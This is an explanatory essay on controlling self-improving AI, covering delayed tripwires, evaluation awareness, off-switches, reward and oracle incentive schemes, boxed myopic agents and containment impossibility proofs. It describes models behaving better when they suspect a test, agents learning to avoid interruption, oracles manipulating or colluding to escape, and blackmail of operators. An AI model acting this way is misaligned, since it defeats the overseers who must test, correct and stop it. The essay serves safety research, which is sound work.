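Anthropic defines "double the pace" as two years' ordinary progress in one year. If more compute and better algorithms together normally multiply a model's effective training resources by 9 in a year, the doubled pace would multiply them by about 81. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough to reach that pace, because twice the input does not necessarily give twice the progress.

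### What delay costs

A system keeps improving between the moment it crosses a threshold and the moment somebody stops it. If its capability doubles every *T* months and the halt comes *d* months after the crossing, it ends up above the threshold by a factor of

2^(*d*/*T*)

METR measures capability by a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

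Suppose a laboratory wants to halt at a time horizon of 80 hours, or two working weeks, but takes two months to notice that the system has crossed this threshold, confirm it and stop. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the system would reach 2^(2/3.6) ≈ 1.5 times the threshold, or about 118 hours. If the time horizon doubled every two weeks instead, the system would reach about 20 times the threshold, or more than 1,600 hours, which is about ten months of full-time work.

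| Delay before the halt | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every month | Doubling every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.01 times the threshold | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 2 weeks | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2 months | 1.5 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 64 | over 8,000 |

Delays of months do occur. On November 5, METR published its view that Anthropic's models of July 15, nearly four months earlier, had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. That is enough time for about one doubling at METR's rate. METR judged the risk from those models low, but the same delay would matter much more if progress were faster.

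A laboratory can allow for a known delay by setting the alarm lower. To stop at 80 hours despite a two-month delay, it would need an alarm at about 54 hours. With a two-week doubling time, the alarm would have to go off at about 4 hours, a level that public models have already passed. A lower alarm therefore works only while growth is fairly slow. Once growth is fast, the laboratory has to shorten the delay, which means testing frequently and automatically, and halting without waiting for a meeting. These figures are optimistic for a system that speeds up its own improvement, because the doubling time would shrink during the delay.

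### Tests that no longer set a ceiling

The reliability of a capability tripwire depends on its tests, and METR's recent work shows how hard it is to keep them difficult enough. Before Claude Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test the model, but they could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought it likely that the model could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the overall trend, the model's mistakes with nuanced instructions, and its poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task.

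When METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, it relied heavily on one research task and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and interview. It found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain. These judgments may well be correct, but a tripwire requires evidence that a system is still below a threshold. When tests don't establish an upper limit on the system's capabilities, that evidence has to come from expert judgment and from the company that wants to continue.

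Harder tests are expensive because METR also has to time people doing the tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks.

Tasks without checkable answers are even harder to score, although they may better indicate whether AI can direct research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.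 METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A company might stop too early if it based its tripwire on coding scores, or too late if it waited for clear evidence of good judgment.

The time horizon is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. An error in these times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a 3.6-month doubling time, an alarm set at a fixed horizon could go off more than four months early or late. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so an alarm based on the rate of growth may be more dependable than one based on the level. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder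 tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

An alarm based on how fast the time horizon rises may also go off when a model's abilities are not growing any faster, because some stretches of the scale are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

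### Models that suspect a test

A tripwire also fails if the system behaves differently when it suspects a test. It might hide a skill to stay below a capability threshold, or avoid misconduct that it would attempt elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

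This figure does not show that suspicion changed the model's behavior. How often the model has the same suspicion in real use also matters, because a model that suspects a test everywhere cannot use the suspicion to tell tests from real work, and might behave well in both. The danger is greatest when a model can distinguish the two accurately.

Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal states, an early form of content monitoring, to look for effects of test awareness on behaviour. An AI investigator examined transcripts of automated tests, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus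 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction, and without such an estimate nobody can correct the test results for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists among its limitations that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in a test environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same change barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative,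 and chose the wording change that had been most revealing in earlier tests. If the result holds more widely, a behavioural tripwire that the model recognizes could miss most of the misconduct it is meant to catch. Developers could reduce the problem by making tests look like ordinary work, or by monitoring ordinary work directly.

Companies cannot keep their capability thresholds secret from their models, because the policies are public and a model may have read them in training. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to hold companies to their commitments. A laboratory can still hide the individual test questions and cut-off scores from the model.

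### Agents that do not learn to avoid the switch

The halt at the end of the loop depends on a working off-switch. Stopping a program on one isolated machine is easy, but a system that learns from experience may learn to avoid being stopped, even if nobody gave it an incentive to do so.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how interrupting an agent can change what it learns to do. They imagine a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching matters more, so it earns a larger reward. But it often rains, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Suppose fetching earns 1, sorting earns 0.6, and interruptions cut the reward to 0 on half of the trips outside. Going out then earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay in, even though the operators only wanted to protect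 it from the rain.

Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent estimates the value of an action as

*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the immediate reward, *γ* is a discount on later rewards, *s*′ is the next situation, and the maximum runs over every action *a*′ available there. The agent counts the best action it could take next, whatever it actually does. A person may force it to come in from the rain, but the best action outside is still to fetch a box, so going out keeps its value of 1 (ignoring the discount). A similar method called Sarsa uses the action that the agent really takes next. Forced actions then lower the estimate to 0.5, and the robot stays in.

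Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that interruptions don't change what the agent eventually learns to do when nobody interrupts it. They also showed that a simple change to Sarsa gives it the same property, and that an idealised agent for any computable, deterministic environment can be made safely interruptible too. The guarantee holds in the limit of long experience and requires the agent to keep exploring, so operators can't interrupt it every time from the start.

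An agent that is indifferent to shutdown has no reason to resist the switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working and might disable it by accident during other work. The proof also assumes a fixed learning rule, so the guarantee does not automatically carry over if a self-improving agent replaces its own rule or trains a successor with a different one.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested a way to give an AI a positive reason to accept shutdown. The AI should be unsure what people want and treat their decisions as evidence about it. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting a person who knows whether the plan is harmful decide is worth 6 on average, because that person will stop the plan if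 it is.

This reason weakens if the AI doubts the person's judgment. In the example, if the person judges correctly with probability *q*, letting them decide is worth 10*q* − 4. When *q* falls below 0.6, the AI estimates that it would do better by ignoring the switch. A system that became much more capable than its operators might reach that conclusion, rightly or wrongly. Russell's proposal is a form of motivation selection, because it shapes what an AI is trying to do. Operators would still need a switch that works without the system's agreement.

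### Switching off many machines at once

Modern AI systems run on many machines, often in several data centers, and operators have to stop every copy. Cluster management software commonly restarts failed jobs automatically, which is useful when hardware breaks but interferes with an emergency stop. An agent may also have started programs on other machines, and these can keep running after the model stops. Saved weights survive a shutdown too, so anyone with access to them can start the model again.

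Operators also have to preserve evidence. Cutting the power is quick and does not depend on the system's software, but it erases working memory, which investigators may need to find out what set off the alarm. Freezing the machines and cutting their network connections preserves the evidence, provided the software that does the freezing is still trustworthy.

An emergency stop could also halt much of a company's work. At Anthropic, where Claude collaborates on more than 90% of research and development, switching off every copy would interrupt nearly all of it. Managers would have a strong reason to wait for more evidence, and the system would keep improving while they waited.

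In September 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed an executive order on AI safety that might lead to the development of an off-switch. A legal duty could make companies prepare and rehearse a shutdown, but operators could still stop only the machines they can identify and control. An off-switch therefore depends on the container having kept the system, and any copies of it, on those machines.

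## Removing the incentive to break out

Incentive methods aim to leave an AI with no reason to break out, whereas containers and off-switches have to hold against whatever it tries. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an AI as going rogue when it values its best rogue option more than its best option within the rules. Incentive methods change what each option leads to without changing the AI's values, which is why Bostrom counts them as capability control.

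Societies already use incentives to influence people. *Superintelligence 13* cites the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks it matters less whether AIs have the right values than whether they keep the peace through the same institutions as people. He thinks people trust their neighbours for the same reason. This approach works while everyone has something to lose by defying the institutions, but a single AI far stronger than everyone else may not.

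### Rewards that operators can withhold

Bostrom's most detailed example is an AI whose only goal is to collect reward codes. Its operators generate the codes before they build the AI, so it can get them only from the operators or by theft. An ordinary reward, by contrast, is a number in a computer's memory, and a system that can edit the memory can give itself the maximum. The operators keep the codes in a secure store and destroy them if the AI tries to seize them.

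A patient AI might still accept some risk now for a plan that would bring it many more codes later. To prevent this, Bostrom makes later codes almost worthless. The first code gives the AI 99% of the most utility it can ever have (utility is a measure of how much it values an outcome). The second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. After *n* codes the AI has this share of the maximum:

1 − 0.01ⁿ

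Danaher's commentary for IEET quotes the other half of the scheme, which requires the AI to believe that cooperating carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next code and that anything else carries at least a 2% risk. Suppose losing the next code means losing all later ones too. If the AI cooperates, the next code alone is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the remaining utility. If it defects, it has at most a 98% chance of getting anything, so defecting is worth at most 0.98, even if success would bring it every code in the store. On these figures, cooperation is better by only a narrow margin.

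The AI must also trust the operators to deliver its reward. If it sees a 3% chance that they will fail to do so however it behaves, stealing the reward with a 98% chance of success becomes the better choice. Bostrom himself warned that an AI that doubted its operators, or feared that they would lose power, might take precautions that endangered people. He also doubted that operators could tell whether the AI's work was good for them. If they could not, they might reward work that only looked useful.

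Self-improvement weakens the scheme because the 2% is the AI's own estimate of its chance of failure, and a more capable version may estimate a lower chance. The operators would have to strengthen the store at least as fast as the system improved. A successor that people trained towards a different goal might have no use for the codes, and the threat to destroy them would then have no effect.

### Anthropic capture

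Bostrom's other example needs no secure store. In anthropic capture, an AI suspects that it is living in a simulation and behaves in the way it thinks the simulators will reward. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning about one's own place in the world and has nothing to do with the company.)

Suppose the AI thinks it is in a simulation with probability *p*. It expects misbehaviour to cost it *L* if it is simulated and to gain it *G* if it is not. Misbehaviour is then unattractive when

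*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*

If *p* is 10%, the loss has to be more than nine times the gain, and if *p* is 1%, more than 99 times. The loss could be that large for an AI with modest wants, which simulators could satisfy with few resources. This is less likely for an AI that wants as much of the real world as it can get, since simulators can offer it little of comparable value.

The AI must also believe that the simulators want it to obey its operators. If it thought they were studying escapes, suspecting that it was in a simulation would encourage it to attempt one. This suspicion could also interfere with other incentives. Bostrom lists the AI's uncertainty about whether it is simulated as one reason the reward codes might fail.

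As a loose parallel in current models, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut much less often in the small experiment when its prompt described the environment as a benchmark. This kind of good behaviour lasts only while the system cannot rule out that it is being tested, and a self-improving system may become better at telling tests from real work.

### Offers to an AI with unknown goals

In Bostrom's proposal, the designers choose the AI's goal, but the developers of existing models often cannot confirm what goals a model has. Carlsmith considers how they might still make cooperation more attractive. For example, they could promise an AI a reward for reporting that it or another AI is misaligned, and give the reward only if the report leads to evidence that people can check independently. If they do not know the AI's goals, they could save a copy of it and reward it later, when better tools for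 identifying those goals exist.

Offering an AI a reward for not breaking out works only if the AI believes the offer. Researchers have sometimes made false offers to models in experiments, which gives later models a reason to doubt real ones. Carlsmith suggests setting up a communication channel that developers never use to deceive a model. A large enough reward may also be hard to provide, particularly if other AIs are offering the same system rewards for helping with a takeover. Some rewards, such as more resources or more freedom, would also weaken the controls on the AI.

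A sufficiently dominant AI could get any of these rewards by taking control, so an offer would add little. Carlsmith is therefore most hopeful about rewarding weaker, earlier AIs, whose work could help make later ones safe. In a self-improvement experiment, offers would have the most influence at the start and less as the AI became more capable.

### An oracle with nothing to gain from its readers

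Two oracle designs express the argument about incentives mathematically. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer in this case.

Switching the oracle off before anyone reads the answer would remove its reason to manipulate people, but also its reason to answer well. The counterfactual oracle avoids this with a random event called an erasure. On most occasions, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read its answer. Occasionally an erasure occurs, and no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer against it. The reward is

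*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity that the operators asked about, and *o* is the oracle's answer. *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose average is highest when the oracle reports its true expectation of *F*. An example is −(*F* − *o*)². If the oracle thinks that *F* is equally likely to be 10 or 20, an answer of 15 scores −25 on average and an answer of 20 scores −50.

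If *E* is the erasure, the oracle's expected reward is

P(*E*) × 𝔼[*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*]

The only term that depends on the answer is the average score in cases where nobody reads it. When someone does read the answer, the reward is zero whatever it says, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers. The oracle does best by predicting what *F* would be if nobody saw its prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. The network learned only from erasures, when nobody read its prediction. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not when people could read the prediction. An oracle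 rewarded for public accuracy would have an incentive to predict 10.5 for that company, because publishing that figure would raise the profit to 10.5. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to steer events, but its published forecasts are wrong whenever people react to them.

The design limits what operators can ask. The automatic scorer must be able to determine the right answer, and the oracle must not be able to influence it. A question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The operators also cannot respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

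Some questions in self-improvement research fit these limits. The operators could ask the oracle how a change written by their own staff would affect a benchmark score, since the automatic scorer can apply the change and run the benchmark. Asking the oracle to write the change is much riskier, because the scorer would have to run the oracle's code, which could affect the scorer or its computer even if no person had read it.

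### An oracle with a short list of answers

People always read the answers of Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle. It chooses from a list *L*, from which the operators have excluded any answer that might lead to its release. The oracle may still prefer to escape, but no answer on the list would achieve that. In one example, the list contains companies and the oracle has to pick the one whose shares will do best over the next week. Its reward is

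*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1)

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r*(*o*) is the rank that the chosen company turns out to have. With 11 companies, the best choice earns 1, the third best earns 0.8 and the worst earns 0.

The oracle must maximize only the reward for its next answer. If it maximized its total reward over many answers, it could build up a dangerous message from pieces that were each harmless. Two oracles could do the same together. Suppose operators believe that 5 bits, or 32 possible answers, are safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask each of two oracles for half of the answer. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. But if they can check only the whole answer, each oracle can supply half of a manipulative message, and both gain reward when it works.

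A short list also does not stop the oracle from influencing events by its choice. If investors buy the shares it names, that alone may make its prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. They also describe a way to ask which research project is most likely to succeed. The operators fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then base the oracle's reward on how much better its choice did.

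A laboratory could use this method to choose among improvements that its own staff had written. If the AI writes the candidates, the operators can no longer assume that all of them are safe, and even a 5-bit answer can select a program of any length.

### The boxed myopic agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) extends the idea of a short-sighted reward to an agent that can hold a conversation. A computer and a human operator exchange text in a sealed room, and the operator enters rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step.

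The agent is "myopic", meaning it chooses actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only after the door opens, and by then it has received all of that reward, so power in the outside world is useless to it. The operator's role is to judge work that no program can score, such as the quality of an argument, not to act as a safeguard.

This argument has a gap, because the agent might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory eventually holds, even if that number changes after the episode. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would alter the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the true belief does.

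Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour world-models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A world-model is the agent's account of how its actions lead to observations and rewards. Before the agent has any evidence, it gives each model a weight proportional to

*β*^*ℓ*, with 0 < *β* < 1

where *ℓ* is the number of memory cells the model may use during an episode. If *β* is ½, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. A model that treats the outside world as frozen during the episode can save memory by working out the changes between episodes, when memory carries no penalty.

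A world-model is "benign" if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. The safety theorem is

lim P(from some episode onward, the agent always plans with a benign model) = 1, as *β* → 0

With a severe enough penalty on memory, designers can make it as likely as they want that the agent will eventually and permanently lose any reason to influence the outside world.

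The proof assumes that any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true model, because it has to represent the outside world as well as the room. It also assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers and that nobody has tampered with the computer.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, the journal version, offers preliminary evidence for the memory assumption. It reports the smallest neural network that performed above the median on each of ten simulated control tasks. These networks tended to be wider for tasks with more variables, from 8 units for a task with three variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But another task with 24 variables needed only 400 units, so a task's difficulty also matters. A better test would compare a task with a larger one that contains it, because that comparison is closer to what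 the theorem assumes.

The result holds only in the limit because the agent has to learn how its world works. The theorem puts no bound on how long that takes, and any fixed penalty may leave some chance that the agent never settles on benign models. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early period is probably safe, because the agent should learn that opening the door ends its rewards well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This argument is less reassuring for a system that has already trained on much of the internet. The agent is also far from anything people could build, since it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives.

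An agent with no goals outside the box can still mislead the operator, because a convincing answer earns as much reward as a correct one. Cohen and colleagues think people could correct this by trial and error. After a bad answer, the operators return better informed and ask for the best argument against the next proposal. Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail more serious. The agent might threaten to cause harm outside the box unless it got a high reward. But it could act there only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing.

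Doing nothing isn't an option if the session is meant to produce something for use outside. In self-improvement research, the operator might leave the room with a design for a successor and then build it. Only the operator's rating of the design before the door opens matters to the agent, so it has no incentive to sabotage the design, but also none to make it safe.

### What happens to the incentive in a successor

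These guarantees apply to an agent with a particular reward structure and, like the guarantee for safely interruptible agents, may not carry over to a successor. If a company trains a new model on a counterfactual oracle's answers and runs it as an ordinary agent, people will read the new model's outputs and act on them while it is still running. The new model may therefore have an incentive to manipulate those people.

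A myopic agent does not care what happens after the episode, so it has no reason to make its successor myopic. If a design with long-term goals would impress the operator more, the agent will propose that design. A self-improving agent that cares about the future has a reason to preserve its goals, since a successor with different goals would not pursue them, but it might still change them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers an AGI that alters its own measure of what is valuable.

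Experimenters would therefore have to apply the same reward rule to each new version and test whether it responds as the theory assumes. The proofs assume that the agent maximises the reward in the formula. Training a neural network with that reward does not ensure that the network will try to maximise it, and tests may not show whether it does.

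## What the impossibility proofs show

Since tests may not show what a successor will do, it would help to have a program that could read another program's code and determine whether running it would hurt anyone. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that no such checker can be right about every program. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond what the proof establishes.

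### The halting problem

The proof builds on a result that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church reached independently in 1936. Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine which will happen for any given program and input. Running the program does not settle the question, because a program still running after a year might stop tomorrow.

Suppose a checker, *H*, could always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether a program halts on a given input. A programmer could then write a program, *Q*, that takes the code of any program and uses *H* to check whether that program would halt if it received its own code as input. If the result is yes, *Q* loops forever. If the result is no, *Q* halts.

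When *Q* is given its own code as input, it runs forever if *H* predicts that it will halt, and halts if *H* predicts that it will run forever. *H* is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers every case correctly.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would also solve the halting problem. They assume that somebody has defined harm precisely enough for a computer to work with. The checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), takes a program *R* and its input *D*, which may be as complicated as the state of the world. It returns "true" if running *R* on *D* would harm people and "false" otherwise. The argument then has four steps:

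1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* with no connection to the outside world. If *T* finishes, HaltHarm runs a routine that is certain to harm people in a finite time.
3. HaltHarm therefore does harm if *T* halts. If *T* never halts, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful routine.
4. Ask the checker about HaltHarm. "True" means that *T* halts, and "false" means that it does not.

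The checker would thus solve the halting problem for every program and input, which is impossible. A control program that runs other programs exactly when they are harmless is impossible too, because it would need the checker.

HaltHarm is not intelligent, so to extend the proof to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any other program and that its language includes an operation that harms people. The right input could then make the machine behave like HaltHarm. This step is weaker than the rest, because a machine may be able to carry out a harmful instruction but not be inclined to. An AI that refused every such instruction would not behave like HaltHarm on any input.

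Rice's theorem, a more general result, makes any question about what programs do undecidable if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived. That would rule out a perfect detector of superintelligence, but researchers can still measure how well a particular system does on particular tasks.

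### How far the theorem reaches

Alfonseca and colleagues ask readers to suppose that people *can* contain a superintelligence perfectly, although the paper's title suggests that it would get out of any container. In their scenario, experts examine the contained superintelligence to decide whether to let it out. The theorem means that no procedure could guarantee the right decision in every case. They cite Yampolskiy's 2012 conclusion that people should never let an AI out of its box. The proof itself relies on isolation working, since it treats *T* as harmless as long as *T* has no contact with the world.

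The claim also narrowed. In a preprint, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) called containment impossible in principle, but in the published version they said this of "total containment". They added that people could use approximate methods, which would at best leave a very small but nonzero error rate.

The theorem applies to ordinary software as much as to AI. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs on connected machines without any formal guarantee of safety, and that in practice this has not led to disaster. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may be right, but the reasons would have to come from the system's capabilities and goals, not from the theorem.

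They use busy beavers to show how hard such questions are in practice. These are simple abstract machines that write as many marks as possible on a blank tape before halting. The best five-state machine known at the time took 47,176,870 steps, and the six-state record was more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. They wrote that nobody knew whether the five-state record could be beaten. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that it could not, and a computer checked the proof. This settled the five-state case, though the general problem is still undecidable.

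### Ways around the theorem

A checker that may refuse some programs does not have to reach the right verdict on every one. A laboratory could use a checker that clears a program only when it finds a proof of safety. If the proofs were sound, its only mistakes would be refusing harmless programs. Type checkers in many programming languages already work this way and reject some code that would have run without trouble. The theorem does not rule out such a checker, because Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if the control strategy also allows everything harmless. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the paper, told the Max Planck Society that the result in effect makes the containment algorithm "unusable". A checker with a deadline remains usable, because it can refuse any program it has not cleared in time.

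A checker that rejects every model it cannot verify would reject almost every successor model, because nobody can currently prove much about how a neural network with billions of weights will behave.

Developers could instead design programs so that proofs are possible. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that the theorem concerns *arbitrary* programs. They propose starting with a few components that provably have a desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat should never output a number above 1. If its last step forces every number into the range from 0 to 1, people can be sure of this without examining the weights. The approach can produce an unlimited number of programs with the property,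 but "does no harm" is much harder to build in than "stays between 0 and 1".

In principle, the theorem also doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A computer with *m* bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If an isolated, deterministic machine runs for more than 2ᵐ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever, so a checker could tell whether it halts by waiting that long. But a machine with one megabit of memory has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with more than 300,000 digits. As Melo and colleagues note, the checker would also need a much larger computer than the one it was checking, and checking that one would require a larger one still.

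A time limit guarantees that a program will halt, but not that anyone can check everything it might do before then. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each input, so in theory a laboratory could test it on every input. But there are roughly 10³⁰¹ possible inputs of just 1,000 bits, the length of about 20 words of text. Melo and colleagues mention a more efficient method, which divides the inputs into regions where the network behaves in a simple way, but they do not apply it to a large model. Even a complete list of outputs would not show how people would react to them, and the harm may depend on those reactions.

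### Containing without predicting

A container can work even if nobody can predict what the program inside it will do. A computer with no network connection cannot send a message to the internet, even if nobody could have foreseen that its program would try. A newer impossibility paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, uses Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. This would not show that the AI can escape a sandbox, since a program that prints random digits is also unpredictable and is no more able to escape because of it.

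Melo and colleagues apply the same idea to outputs. A judge program checks each output before release and replaces any it rejects with a harmless standard answer, so nobody needs to predict what the model will produce. The guarantee covers only what the judge can detect, and Melo and colleagues see defining the judge as the main practical difficulty. A series of individually acceptable outputs could also add up to a harmful plan.

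The filter works only if the model always finishes, since otherwise there may be nothing to judge. Language models usually meet this condition because their operators stop them after a set number of steps. An agent runs a model again and again, and this outer loop may have no end, so the question of halting comes back. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state, a use of resource caps that makes a system easier to check without necessarily making it weaker. They also suggest giving the agent a utility

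*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*)

where *R* is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C* is a cost that rises with running time *t* until it exceeds any possible reward. This gives the agent a reason to stop, whereas the counter stops it regardless of its goals. Like a tripwire, the counter would have to be outside the code that the agent may edit.

None of these replies addresses the informal arguments of Chalmers and Vinge, who worried about what a confined system could achieve through the people who read its answers.

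### Yampolskiy's wider case

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy goes beyond the theorem and asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. This question covers a system's goals and the orders people give it, as well as its container. He points out that nobody has proved such control possible even in principle, although computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before committing resources to it. He focuses on the hardest case, a recursively self-improving superintelligence, and concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for completely safe AI. He considers that insufficient for existential risks, because there is "no such thing as partial safety".

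Yampolskiy is right that a developer who claims a container will hold any future system has no proof of it. But the lack of a proof that control is possible does not show that it is impossible. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone might ever think of, so a single working design would refute it. Yudkowsky also distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy wants to give a proof, and the undecidability theorem gives him one against a universal checker. But several of his other arguments, such as the ambiguity of human orders and the difficulty of measuring safety, give reasons to expect trouble without proving that control is impossible.

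The proofs focus on the worst case, a self-improving superintelligence. If people could control one, they could probably control weaker systems too, but failing to control it would not imply failing to control weaker systems. Yampolskiy accepts that a program that plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable, and that people may get several attempts at the easier problems. Most experiments involve systems somewhere between a tic-tac-toe program and a superintelligence.

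His remark about partial safety seems to confuse how bad a catastrophe would be with how likely it is. A catastrophe may be all or nothing, but cutting its probability from 10% to 1% is still worth a great deal. The argument is stronger against relying on containment permanently. Small risks add up over years of use, as they do over many questions to an oracle, and the yearly risk would probably rise as the system improved. Yampolskiy notes wide agreement that capability control is at best temporary, which is compatible with using it for a short experiment.

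### What proof can do for the container

Alfonseca and colleagues also considered formal verification, which means specifying exactly what a program should do and then proving mathematically that it does so. They thought it useless for containing a superintelligence because it works only on restricted kinds of program. But a container can be such a program even if the AI inside it is not.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (a very small operating-system kernel) whose developers proved that its code meets its specification. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years, which helps explain why most sandboxes have no such proof.

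In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 kernel, completed the proof that seL4 isolates programs from one another on AArch64, a common type of Arm processor. Under the stated assumptions, a program can learn or change only what it is authorised to. The proof is about the kernel, so it holds for whatever program runs on top. A self-improving system can therefore rewrite itself repeatedly without invalidating the proof, as long as it cannot alter the kernel or its permissions.

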